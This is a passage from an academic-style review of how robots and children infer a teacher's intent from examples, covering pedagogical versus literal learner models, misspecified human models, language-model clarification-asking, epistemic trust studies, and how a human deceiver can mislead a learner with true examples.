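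One possible explanation is that some of the people asked to teach behaved literally. The pedagogical model described 70.0% of them better than the literal model did. Among people who were only doing the task, the literal model was the better description for 89.7%. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70.0% of teachers were pedagogical and the rest literal, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This drop doesn't explain the whole gap, because a pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy would still have been more accurate than the literal one.

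People might also switch between the two styles from one step to the next. A model in which everyone acted pedagogically on half of their steps fitted the group far better than either pure model. The pragmatic robot was still 97% accurate with simulated teachers who followed this model, and 90% accurate when each simulated teacher used the mixture that best fitted one real person. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in ways they haven't identified, and that these hurt the pragmatic robot more.

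This result comes from a single game and only about 30 people who were asked to teach, so it is a reason for caution about one pragmatic model and doesn't show that all of them fail. People who watched the same paths judged the colours slightly better when they knew that the player was teaching. Pu and colleagues' pragmatic learner also beat their literal one on lessons that people had designed for a literal robot. Their literal learner assumed weak sampling, though, which left more room for improvement from taking into account how people chose their examples.

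### When better predictions lead to worse inferences

The pragmatic robot did no better when Milli and Dragan gave it the model in which people mix the two styles, even though that model predicted people's steps much more accurately.

One model can predict people's behaviour better than another and still be worse for working out what they want, as an example with nine observations shows. In a version of that example with objects on a shelf, a robot has records of nine lessons, three about "red things" and six about "cups", and two models of how people teach.

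| | Red plate | Red cup | Blue cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons on "red things" | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lessons on "cups" | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model A, "red things" | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model A, "cups" | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model B, "red things" | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model B, "cups" | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the records perfectly. It gives the nine choices a combined probability of (2/3)^6 (1/3)^3, or about 0.0033. Model B gives them (2/3)^4 (1/3)^5, or about 0.0008, so the choices are four times as probable under Model A.

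Now suppose the robot has to infer the rule from the object, starting with equal priors. The red plate and the blue cup each identify the rule under both models, so only the three lessons with the red cup matter. Under Model A, the red cup is equally likely to mean either rule, so the probability of getting all three lessons right is (1/2)^3, or 0.125. Under Model B, the red cup means "cups" with probability 2/3. Two of the three lessons were about cups, so the probability is (2/3)^2(1/3), or about 0.148.

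Model B wins because one error cancels another. Two-thirds of the lessons were about cups, but the robot started with equal priors. If it had started with a probability of 2/3 for "cups", Model A would have scored 0.148 and Model B 0.128. This example depends on the wrong prior, but in general a model can predict people better while being slightly worse at telling one aim from another. The robot's inference from an action depends only on how much more likely the action is under one rule than under another. A model can improve its predictions by learning that people often pause halfway, but if they do so equally often whatever they want, this doesn't help the robot infer their aims.

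Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, offer some reassurance. They measure the difference between the robot's model and real behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Under certain conditions, the expected error in the inferred reward satisfies:

E[‖inferred θ − true θ‖²] ≤ (2/*c*) × average divergence

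θ stands for the numbers that define the reward function. The constant *c* comes from the main condition, strong log-concavity. This condition roughly requires that making chocolate more rewarding never causes someone who prefers chocolate to switch to vanilla. Many natural biases satisfy it, although Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it.

Without the condition, a tiny modelling error can cause a huge error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues prove this by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the robot happened to observe, a mismatch that is unlikely to occur by chance. In their experiments with simulated biases and human demonstrations, small modelling errors didn't lead to large reward errors.

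They describe this as a guarantee that better models of people will steadily improve the inferred reward, but a better model only lowers the upper limit on the error. The error can still rise while staying below that limit, so their result doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan's.

### Options the teacher never had

A robot can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

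Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of error on four grids with patches of lava. A simulated person chose the best path from one set of options, and a robot interpreted the choice as if it came from a different set. Regret is how much less reward the robot earned than a robot that knew the real options, so negative regret means the mistake happened to help. The "best path" is the best one in either set.

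| Robot's mistake about the person's options | Was the best path open to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Left some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| Added some | Yes | −0.04 |
| Left some out and added others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Added some | No | 0.228 |
| Left some out and added others | No | 2.059 |

The top two rows differ only in which set is real and which is assumed. If the person would choose the same path from either set, swapping the two sets turns any loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues proved that these losses and gains cancel out on average when each mistake is as likely as its reverse.

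The median regret was zero in every row, so the 2.059 reflects a few cases of very high regret, the worst of which was 24.7. In one example, the person had only two paths, both long and full of lava, and took the slightly better one. The robot assumed that every other available path was shorter and had less lava, so it concluded that the person wanted a long walk through lava, when they wanted the opposite.

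Freedman and colleagues chose most of these sets at random, but they also tried a more realistic bias. Their simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the end of a task. The best path never reached the goal, so the person took a long route through lava instead. The robot inferred that the person had considered the better path and rejected it, and its regret was 0.666.

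Literal robots can make this kind of error, as the one in these simulations did, but pragmatic robots are more prone to it. When the red plate is in another room and the robot doesn't know that, a literal robot that sees the red cup gives "red things" a probability of 1/4, instead of the 2/5 it would give if it knew. A pragmatic robot gives it 1/7 instead of 6/13.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming that people had many options, which makes the worst disasters less likely. This seems sensible for a literal robot. But a pragmatic robot also draws conclusions from the options people didn't take, so assuming an option the person didn't have, such as showing the red plate, can mislead it. Their other suggestion, that the robot should check with the person what was possible, is safer.

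### Reasoning less

A learner can limit the damage from assuming the wrong kind of teacher by limiting its rounds of recursive reasoning. The table shows the expected log loss for robots that reason about the red cup for different numbers of rounds, when the teacher is either literal or reasons for one round.

| Robot's rounds of reasoning | Teacher who reasons for one round | Literal teacher |
|---|---|---|
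| 0 | 0.416 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.372 | 0.761 |
| 2 | 0.381 | 0.842 |
| 5 | 0.430 | 1.019 |
| 66 | 0.711 | 1.773 |

A robot that reasons about the teacher for two rounds loses little if the teacher stops at one. A robot that reasons for five rounds would do better not to reason about the teacher at all, even though the teacher really is teaching. Since experiments give only mixed evidence that people reason beyond one round, a robot has little to gain from going further in a case like this.

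Milli and Dragan's results suggest using a literal robot, with zero rounds. But a literal model of people can be badly wrong for reasons unrelated to teaching. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares robots that know how a simulated person is irrational with robots that treat everyone as noisily optimal. Assuming noisy optimality did far more harm than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they don't see a larger one further off. A robot that thinks they saw both will conclude that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one.

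*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* argues, in reply to Milli and Dragan, that a pragmatic robot is easier to correct even when its model of the person is inaccurate, because its behaviour depends more on what the person does. In the paper's block-building game, a literal robot that starts fairly sure of the wrong shape will finish that shape whichever move the person makes.

The game also shows how this responsiveness can lead to mistakes. Suppose people want the shape that allows only one correct move 20% of the time, and the shape that allows either of two moves 80% of the time. The robot knows these percentages, and people never make mistakes. By our own calculation, a literal robot always builds the more common shape, so it is wrong 20% of the time. A pragmatic robot is never wrong with people who are teaching, but it is wrong 40% of the time with literal people. Half the time, literal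 people who want the common shape make the move that the robot takes to mean the rarer one. So the pragmatic robot makes fewer mistakes than the literal robot only if more than half of people are teaching.

Average accuracy may not be the only thing that matters, though. Someone who sees the pragmatic robot build the wrong shape can learn to make the other move next time, while no move they could learn would help with the literal robot. This is a good reason to prefer a pragmatic robot where people will use it repeatedly, although the argument is still only mathematical.

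Milli and Dragan suggest instead building robots that people find easier to teach. In the red cup example, this would help more than any change to the robot's assumptions. If half of people are teaching, a literal robot's average loss is 0.555, and a robot that always knew who was teaching would reduce this only to 0.532. If the other half also started teaching, the literal robot's loss would fall to 0.416.

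Simulations of word learning also suggest that explicit teachers help every kind of learner. In *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024) trained neural networks to pick out a coloured shape from a speaker's description. Some speakers were more explicit, while others left more for the listener to infer.

| Listener | Accuracy after learning from explicit speakers | Accuracy after learning from concise speakers |
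|---|---|---|
| Literal | 80.7% | 79.1% |
| Pragmatic | 84.8% | 83.2% |

Both listeners learned more from the explicit speakers, who used slightly longer descriptions. The pragmatic listener did better with either speaker. This may not count against a literal default, because even the explicit speakers chose their words to help a literal listener, which makes them pedagogical teachers in Milli and Dragan's sense. The simulations didn't include a speaker who made no effort to be informative.

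### Working out who is teaching

A robot could also estimate how pedagogical each person is. People seem to do something similar in conversation. If someone asks for "the big cake", listeners usually expect there to be a smaller one too. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes a 2011 eye-tracking study by Grodner and Sedivy in which listeners made this kind of inference with one speaker but showed no sign of it with another.

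A robot would need feedback to do the same. Suppose it starts out 50% sure that a person is pedagogical, and somehow learns after each lesson what the person meant. If the person meant "red things" and showed the red plate, the robot's estimate would rise to 62%. Five such lessons in a row would raise it from 50% to 91%. But a lesson on "red cups" would not change the estimate, because both kinds of teacher always show the red cup.

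*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with pairs of language-model agents that had to coordinate without talking. An agent at depth 0 didn't consider how its partner would reason, an agent at depth 1 assumed its partner was at depth 0, and an agent at depth 2 assumed its partner was at depth 1. Pairs whose depths differed by one took an average of 44 to 51 steps to make and deliver a soup in a simulated kitchen, while other pairs took an average of 84 to 100 steps, with a limit of 100.

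The researchers then built an agent that tracked which depth best predicted its partner's moves. It took between 44 and 58 steps with partners of any fixed depth, which recovered most of the loss. But two adaptive agents could mispredict each other. In a simple game where partners scored only by choosing different options, two agents that always acted on their best guess scored zero. Agents that sometimes acted on less likely guesses averaged between 64 and 68 points out of 75. A robot that adapts to a person should probably also allow for its best guess being wrong, because the person may be adapting to the robot.

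These agents found out after every step whether their prediction had been right. A robot that watches someone put a cup on a shelf may not find out what the person meant until much later, so it would learn about its teacher more slowly.

### Asking

A robot that isn't sure how to interpret an example can ask. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested whether language models ask the right people. The models followed instructions for building with coloured blocks, and 12 of the 20 instructions from each speaker left out a colour or a number. One speaker, Pia, left out a detail only when the builder could correctly assume that it matched the previous structure. With the other speaker, Lisa, this assumption was right in only four of the 12 cases.

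A correct structure earned ten points, a wrong one lost ten, and asking a question lost five. Asking is worthwhile when the builder is less than 75% sure of the structure, assuming the answer makes the correct one clear. A builder who knew both speakers would never ask Pia a question and would ask Lisa about all 12 incomplete instructions.

| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Accuracy |
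|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

None of the models came close to this strategy. GPT-5.1 asked hardly any questions, and the other two questioned Pia almost as often as Lisa. Yet in a separate experiment, all three had rated their confidence lower when following Lisa's incomplete instructions, and GPT-5.1 had shown the largest difference. The models didn't use Lisa's lower reliability when deciding whether to ask, even though their confidence ratings reflected it. When the researchers asked them to compare the speakers, the models said Lisa left out information more often, although both speakers had done so equally often.

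In an earlier study with the same instructions, half of the participants typed at least one question even though nobody answered. They did so on 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's. So people adjusted to the speaker, though less sharply than the ideal builder. All three language models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The task also used instructions, so it doesn't show how the models would interpret examples.

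The robot's assumptions about the teacher affect whether it asks a question. Suppose the scoring is the same, and the robot can ask which of the three rules the person means. After seeing the red cup, a literal robot is 50% sure the rule is "red cups", and a robot that reasons for one round is 71% sure, so both should ask. A robot that reasons for two rounds is 80% sure, so it won't ask. If the person was only tidying up, "red cups" is right half the time, so this robot averages zero points, when asking would have earned it five.

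The robot also learns more from some questions than from others. If it asks whether the person chose the red cup in order to teach, an honest answer lets it decide only whether to give "red cups" a probability of 1/2 or 5/7. If it asks whether the red plate and the blue cup belong on the shelf, the two answers identify the rule, whatever the person's reason for picking up the red cup.

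## How do learners decide whom to trust, and how can a teacher mislead them?

A learner can identify the rule by asking whether the red plate and the blue cup belong on the shelf, but only if the person they ask knows the answers and is willing to give them. Psychologists use "epistemic trust" to mean a learner's estimate of whether an informant is knowledgeable and means to help.

A teacher can fail the learner through ignorance, indifference or deceit. An ignorant teacher doesn't know the concept, but may carefully teach a mistaken version of it. An indifferent teacher knows the concept but doesn't care what the learner concludes. A deceiver knows the concept and wants the learner to get it wrong.

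If the person had guessed the shelf rule at random from the robot's list, the robot would learn nothing from the red cup, and each rule would keep its probability of 1/3. If the person knew the rule and picked at random from the objects that fit it, the robot should give "red cups" a probability of 1/2, as under strong sampling. Deceivers are harder to allow for because they can mislead with true examples as well as false ones.

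The exponent α in the teaching model can represent both indifference and deceit. When α is zero, the teacher ignores the learner's beliefs, and when it is negative, the teacher favours examples that make the learner doubt the truth. Ignorance has to be modelled separately, because a teacher who is wrong about the concept can have any α.

### Inferring knowledge and intent together

A child who hears an adult call an unfamiliar object a "dax" has to judge the name and the adult at the same time. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, modelled this as a single inference:

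P(*s*, *k*, *g* | *ℓ*) ∝ P(*ℓ* | *s*, *k*, *g*) P(*s*) P(*k*) P(*g*)

Here *s* is the object's correct name, *ℓ* is the name the informant gives, *k* is whether the informant is knowledgeable, and *g* is whether they mean to help. A knowledgeable informant believes the correct name, and an ignorant one believes a name picked at random. Helpful informants use α = 1 to choose what to say, and unhelpful ones use α = −1.

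In a later version of the model, helpful informants always give the name they believe is right, and deceivers always give a different one. Knowledgeable helpers are therefore always right, and knowledgeable deceivers are always wrong. If there are four possible names, ignorant informants of either kind are right a quarter of the time, because a deceiver who is mistaken about the right name can give it by accident.

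When the child already knows the object's name, the same equation describes what the child learns about the informant. For example, an adult might call a ball a shoe. The table shows how this one mistake changes the child's beliefs, which we calculated using the starting values that Shafto and colleagues found for each age.

| Belief | Four-year-olds, before and after | Three-year-olds, before and after |
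|---|---|---|
| The informant was trying to help | 60%, 33% | 90%, 75% |
| The informant knew the name | 60%, 44% | 60%, 17% |
| The informant's next name will be right | 46%, 33% | 64%, 54% |

The four-year-old in the model doubts the adult's intentions more than their knowledge, because a knowledgeable deceiver would always get the name wrong. The three-year-old starts out almost sure that people are helpful, so ignorance is the more likely explanation. The last row changes less because the model allows people to be helpful or knowledgeable on one occasion and not on the next.

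### Choosing between two speakers

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which children watch two people name familiar objects, then hear them give different names for an unfamiliar one. *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) reports three such experiments with 119 children. Four-year-olds preferred to ask and believe a speaker who had named everything correctly over one who had got every name wrong, but three-year-olds didn't. Both ages preferred a speaker who knew the names to one who admitted not knowing them.

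Outside a laboratory, few people are always right or always wrong. In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) therefore varied how often each speaker was right about four familiar objects. Their first experiment tested 41 children. The table shows how often the children accepted the more accurate speaker's names for new objects.

| How often the two speakers had been right | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
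|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% | 50% | 80% |

When one speaker had made one mistake and the other had made four, the three-year-olds chose between them at random. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that children of this age distrust anyone who has made an error, while four-year-olds compare how many errors each person makes. In a second experiment with 57 children, four-year-olds also accepted more names from a speaker who had been right 75% of the time than from one who had been right 25% of the time, but they weren't reliably more likely to ask the more accurate speaker for a name. Three-year-olds didn't favor her either when asking for names or when accepting them.

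The three-year-olds in the first experiment did better than those in Koenig and Harris's study, possibly because the speakers were easier to tell apart. The experimenter referred to the speakers by shirt colour, and they stayed in the same seats. So some of the difference between age groups may come from how well children keep track of who said what.

A speaker's mistakes don't show whether the speaker was ignorant or deceitful, and children may not need to decide which. Pasquini and colleagues also asked the children what somebody would expect to find in a crayon box full of candles if they hadn't looked inside. The 18 children who got every such question wrong still favoured the more accurate speaker, averaging 19.7 out of 30, where guessing would give 15. They could apparently avoid an unreliable person without understanding that people can hold false beliefs.

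The size of an error is some evidence of its cause. A person who calls a tiger a lion has probably made an honest mistake, which is less likely if they call it a clock. *Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust*, by Eaves and Shafto (2016), describes an experiment in which six- and seven-year-olds preferred a speaker whose errors were close to the truth, but four- and five-year-olds showed no preference.

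Children also use evidence other than a speaker's past accuracy, such as familiarity. In Corriveau and Harris's *Choosing your informant* (2009), children at first preferred their own preschool teacher to a stranger, but four-year-olds switched after the teacher misnamed familiar objects and the stranger named them correctly. Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris (2013) found that four-year-olds accepted names from the more accurate of two speakers regardless of her accent.

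When children don't know the right name themselves, they can judge informants by whether they agree with each other instead of by their past accuracy. In another experiment, three people repeatedly pointed to one object and a fourth pointed to a different one. Children sided with the three, and later slightly preferred one of them to the dissenter as a source of new names. Eaves and Shafto explain that this is sensible because three people choosing at random among three objects would all agree only one time in nine, and would do so four times in a row only once in 6,561. This assumes that the people choose independently, so a group that planned its answers could mislead children.

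Learners can go along with a group without believing it. Eaves and Shafto cite a study in which children agreed with a group that a shorter line was the longest, then used the longer line when they had to build a bridge.

### When the informant is a liar

If a child knows that an informant is guessing, the best response is to ignore them. An informant who reliably lies is more useful, at least when there are only two options, because the child can choose the one the informant didn't recommend.

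Shafto and colleagues describe an experiment by Mascaro and Sperber that used this difference. The experimenter hid a sweet under one of two cups, and an informant looked under both. Before the informant pointed to a cup, the experimenter warned the child that this informant was a "big liar" who always told lies. Four-year-olds had always followed the informant's pointing before the warning, but after it they chose the other cup about 77% of the time. Three-year-olds followed the pointing despite the warning.

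The four-year-olds must have done more than judge the informant unreliable, since that alone would have led them to choose each cup about half the time. The younger children's choices are harder to interpret. These children may have expected everyone to be helpful, as the model suggests, but Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that the children may not have understood the word "liar".

In an experiment by Couillard and Woodward, an adult hid a sticker under one of two cups, out of the child's sight, then pointed to the empty one. The adult did this ten times, and the child kept the sticker whenever they found it. Children of about three years and three months chose the empty cup more often than children close to four. But when the adult placed a marker on the empty cup instead of pointing, the younger children did much better. They could learn to go against a misleading signal, so their difficulty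 seems related to pointing itself. This may be because three-year-olds have seen people point helpfully many times but have probably seen few markers on cups.

### What changes with age

Shafto and colleagues' model reproduced the four-year-olds' choices fairly well (r = 0.82) in four sets of experiments, on accuracy, familiarity, agreement and lying. The researchers fitted the starting values of 60% to the experiments on accuracy and agreement, but chose separate values for the familiar teacher and the liar, so the close match is partly due to how they set these values.

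They also concluded that children's expectations about helpfulness change between ages three and four. Their method couldn't have shown a change in expectations about knowledge, because they fixed the knowledge value for three-year-olds at 60% and adjusted only the helpfulness value.

Eaves and Shafto removed this restriction and used many more experiments, with 24 groups of participants from 11 studies, ranging from eight-month-olds to adults. For each group, the researchers tried 4,000 combinations of starting beliefs and kept the five that best reproduced the results. They then checked which beliefs changed with age, using a statistical method that looks for dependencies of any shape.

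Children's belief that people are helpful became weaker and more flexible between 18 months and five and a half years, while their beliefs about how much people know showed no clear change. Changes in beliefs about helpfulness can have large effects in this model. With four possible names and no other information about the informants, a helpful informant gives the right name five times as often as an unhelpful one, while a knowledgeable informant gives it only twice as often as an ignorant one.

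This is better evidence than the 2012 fit, but it still depends heavily on a few experiments. The estimate for 18-month-olds comes from one study of how long infants looked at people who misnamed things. For eight-month-olds, one of the best-fitting combinations put the expected chance of helpfulness at only 27%, which doesn't suggest that trust starts high and then declines. The analysis left out the "big liar" experiment because the model couldn't represent the experimenter's warning. That left Couillard and Woodward's as the only study of deception, and Eaves and Shafto acknowledge that their conclusion depends partly on including it.

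They also predict that if children learn from experience that people can be unhelpful, those who have older siblings or attend preschool should become discerning earlier. Testing this could separate the effect of experience from that of age.

### Vigilance or trust by default

In 2010, Dan Sperber and colleagues introduced the term "epistemic vigilance" for the ways people guard against misinformation, whether from honest mistakes or deceit. People can be vigilant about a source, by asking whether it is competent and honest, or about a claim, by checking whether it fits what they already believe. Sperber and colleagues argue that communication would not have lasted without such safeguards, because listeners who were regularly misled would have stopped listening.

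On the opposing view, learners start by trusting everybody. Eaves and Shafto interpret natural pedagogy, Csibra and Gergely's theory of how infants respond to eye contact and speech, to mean that children are born strongly believing that all informants are helpful and knowledgeable. Children would then spend their early years learning the exceptions.

There is some evidence that children start out trusting speakers. *Early tracking of informant accuracy and inaccuracy* reports experiments that included a neutral speaker, who drew attention to objects without naming them. Four-year-olds preferred an accurate speaker to the neutral one and the neutral speaker to an inaccurate one. Three-year-olds avoided the inaccurate speaker but did not prefer the accurate speaker to the neutral one, perhaps because they expected speakers to be accurate anyway.

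The two views are partly compatible, because a learner can trust people by default and still respond to evidence against them. For example, suppose two children differ only in how much they trust an informant at first. Both think that an adult is ten times as likely to call somebody a liar when it is true as when it is false. If an adult then calls the informant a liar, a child who was 60% sure that the informant was helpful would be only 13% sure, and should choose the other cup. A child who was 90% sure would still be 47% sure, and would have little reason to prefer either cup.

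Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) combine the views differently, proposing that a fast, automatic process supplies a default judgment about whom to believe and that a slower, more effortful process starts in certain circumstances. This could help explain why children seem discerning in some experiments and gullible in others, but the proposal needs an independent account of when the slower process starts.

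Trust could also be the default without being innate. In a thesis on the same models, Eaves argues that infants see enough helpful behaviour to learn that people choose examples for them, and that being born with this assumption would not make them learn any faster. This argument rests on simulations, so it shows only that infants could learn to trust teachers.

### Misleading with true examples

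The informants in these experiments misled children by giving false names or pointing to empty cups, so a child could catch them by checking what they said. Shafto and colleagues note that real deceivers sometimes tell the truth to mislead, and leave this possibility to later work.

Teaching by example offers many opportunities for this kind of deception. Suppose the person's rule is "red things" and they want the robot to get it wrong. The red plate would give the rule away, so they show the red cup, which does belong on the shelf. The robot's conclusion depends on what it assumes about the person.

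| What the robot assumes about the red cup | Belief in "red cups" | Belief in "red things", the true rule |
|---|---|---|
| The person picked it without regard to the rule, then labelled it | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The person drew it at random from the objects that belong | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| A helpful teacher chose it, one round of reasoning | 5/7 | 1/7 |
| A helpful teacher chose it, two rounds | 4/5 | 1/10 |
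| A helpful teacher chose it, five rounds | 17/19 | 1/19 |

The deceiver misleads a pragmatic robot more than a literal one, because the pragmatic robot takes the missing red plate as evidence for "red cups". The deceiver relies on this inference, and each further round of reasoning makes the deception work better. The robot would make the same error with an honest person who was only tidying up, but that person would show the red plate half the time, while the deceiver never shows it.

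A deceiver who can give several examples can also mislead a robot that assumes strong sampling. If the deceiver kept showing the red cup, or sent only photographs with the lamp on, the robot would become more confident in the wrong rule with each example.

Only a robot that assumes weak sampling is immune, because a true example never contradicts the true rule and so can never lower the robot's belief in it. A deceiver can still keep this robot from learning anything by choosing examples that fit every rule the robot is considering.

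Theorists of language learning have studied an extreme version of this problem. In *Learning from others*, Shafto and colleagues describe Gold's proof that no learner can identify a language from examples if the range of possible languages is broad enough. The proof assumes that all the sentences are genuine, but that an adversary selects them and controls which ones come first in order to fool the learner. The problem is much easier if the sentences are a random sample.

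### Allowing for a deceiver

A pragmatic robot can protect itself by allowing for an unhelpful teacher. Suppose a deceiver always shows the true example that would leave a trusting robot least convinced of the real rule. A deceiver whose rule is "red things" or "cups" then always shows the red cup. So does one whose rule is "red cups", because no other object fits that rule. If the robot knew the teacher was a deceiver, it would therefore learn nothing about the rule from seeing the red cup.

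A robot that isn't sure should average over the two kinds of teacher, and it should also revise its opinion of the teacher.

| Chance of a deceiver before the example | Belief in "red cups" after it | Chance of a deceiver after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.71 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.64 | 19% |
| 20% | 0.58 | 35% |
| 37.5% | 0.50 | 56% |
| 50% | 0.45 | 68% |
| 100% | 0.33 | 100% |

A small suspicion removes only part of the confidence the robot gains by assuming that the person is teaching. At 37.5% suspicion, the robot is as confident as a literal robot, and above that it should be less confident. Seeing the red cup also makes the robot more suspicious, because a helpful teacher would show it only 7/15 of the time on average. This is unfair to an honest teacher of "red cups", who has no other object to show. Showing the red plate removes the suspicion at once.

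To identify a deceiver from their record, the robot would have to learn afterwards what the rule was and consider which examples the person had passed over. Tracking accuracy would not work, because a person who shows the red cup every time the rule is "red things" has never said anything false. Children in any of the experiments would have preferred that speaker.

Even then, the robot could mistake indifference for deceit. Suppose it starts out thinking there is an 80% chance that the person is helpful, a 15% chance that they are indifferent and a 5% chance that they are deceptive. It then sees three lessons in which the person shows the red cup and the rule turns out to be "red things". The chance that the person is deceptive rises to 67%, but there is still a 25% chance that they didn't care which object they picked. Lessons where the rule is "red cups" would not help the robot tell the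 difference, because all three kinds of teacher would show the same object.

Adults consider what a teacher left out if they know what the teacher knew. In *Not by number alone*, Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues showed 1,024 adults cartoons of a man who discovered one, two or all four functions of a gadget and then taught some of them to a woman. The adults gave lower ratings to a teacher who showed two functions if he had known all four than if he had known only those two. The usefulness of the functions he showed affected the ratings only when he had held others back.

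People became more forgiving of ignorance after answering questions about what the teacher knew and intended. Their ratings of a man who knew only one function and taught it rose by 0.77 points on a seven-point scale, while their ratings of a man who knew all four and taught one fell by 0.12. The researchers excluded another 462 people for failing checks. Most of them must have misremembered what the teacher knew or taught, so the results apply to people who were paying attention.

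Bass and colleagues' model represents a teacher's quality as a number, α, between 0 and 1. Each demonstration takes effort, so an indifferent teacher shows little. Because α can't be negative, the model would treat a teacher who hid three functions to mislead the learner as if he were lazy. The ratings can't show whether people distinguished deception from laziness either, because the cartoons gave the teacher no reason to deceive.

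The participants also had an advantage over the woman, because they had watched the man discover the functions. A learner who can't see what a teacher knows can still make it harder for the teacher to mislead with selected truths by asking about particular examples. If the robot asks whether the red plate belongs, a deceiver whose rule is "red things" has to reveal the rule, refuse to answer or lie. The robot could catch the lie later if anyone else put the red plate on the shelf.
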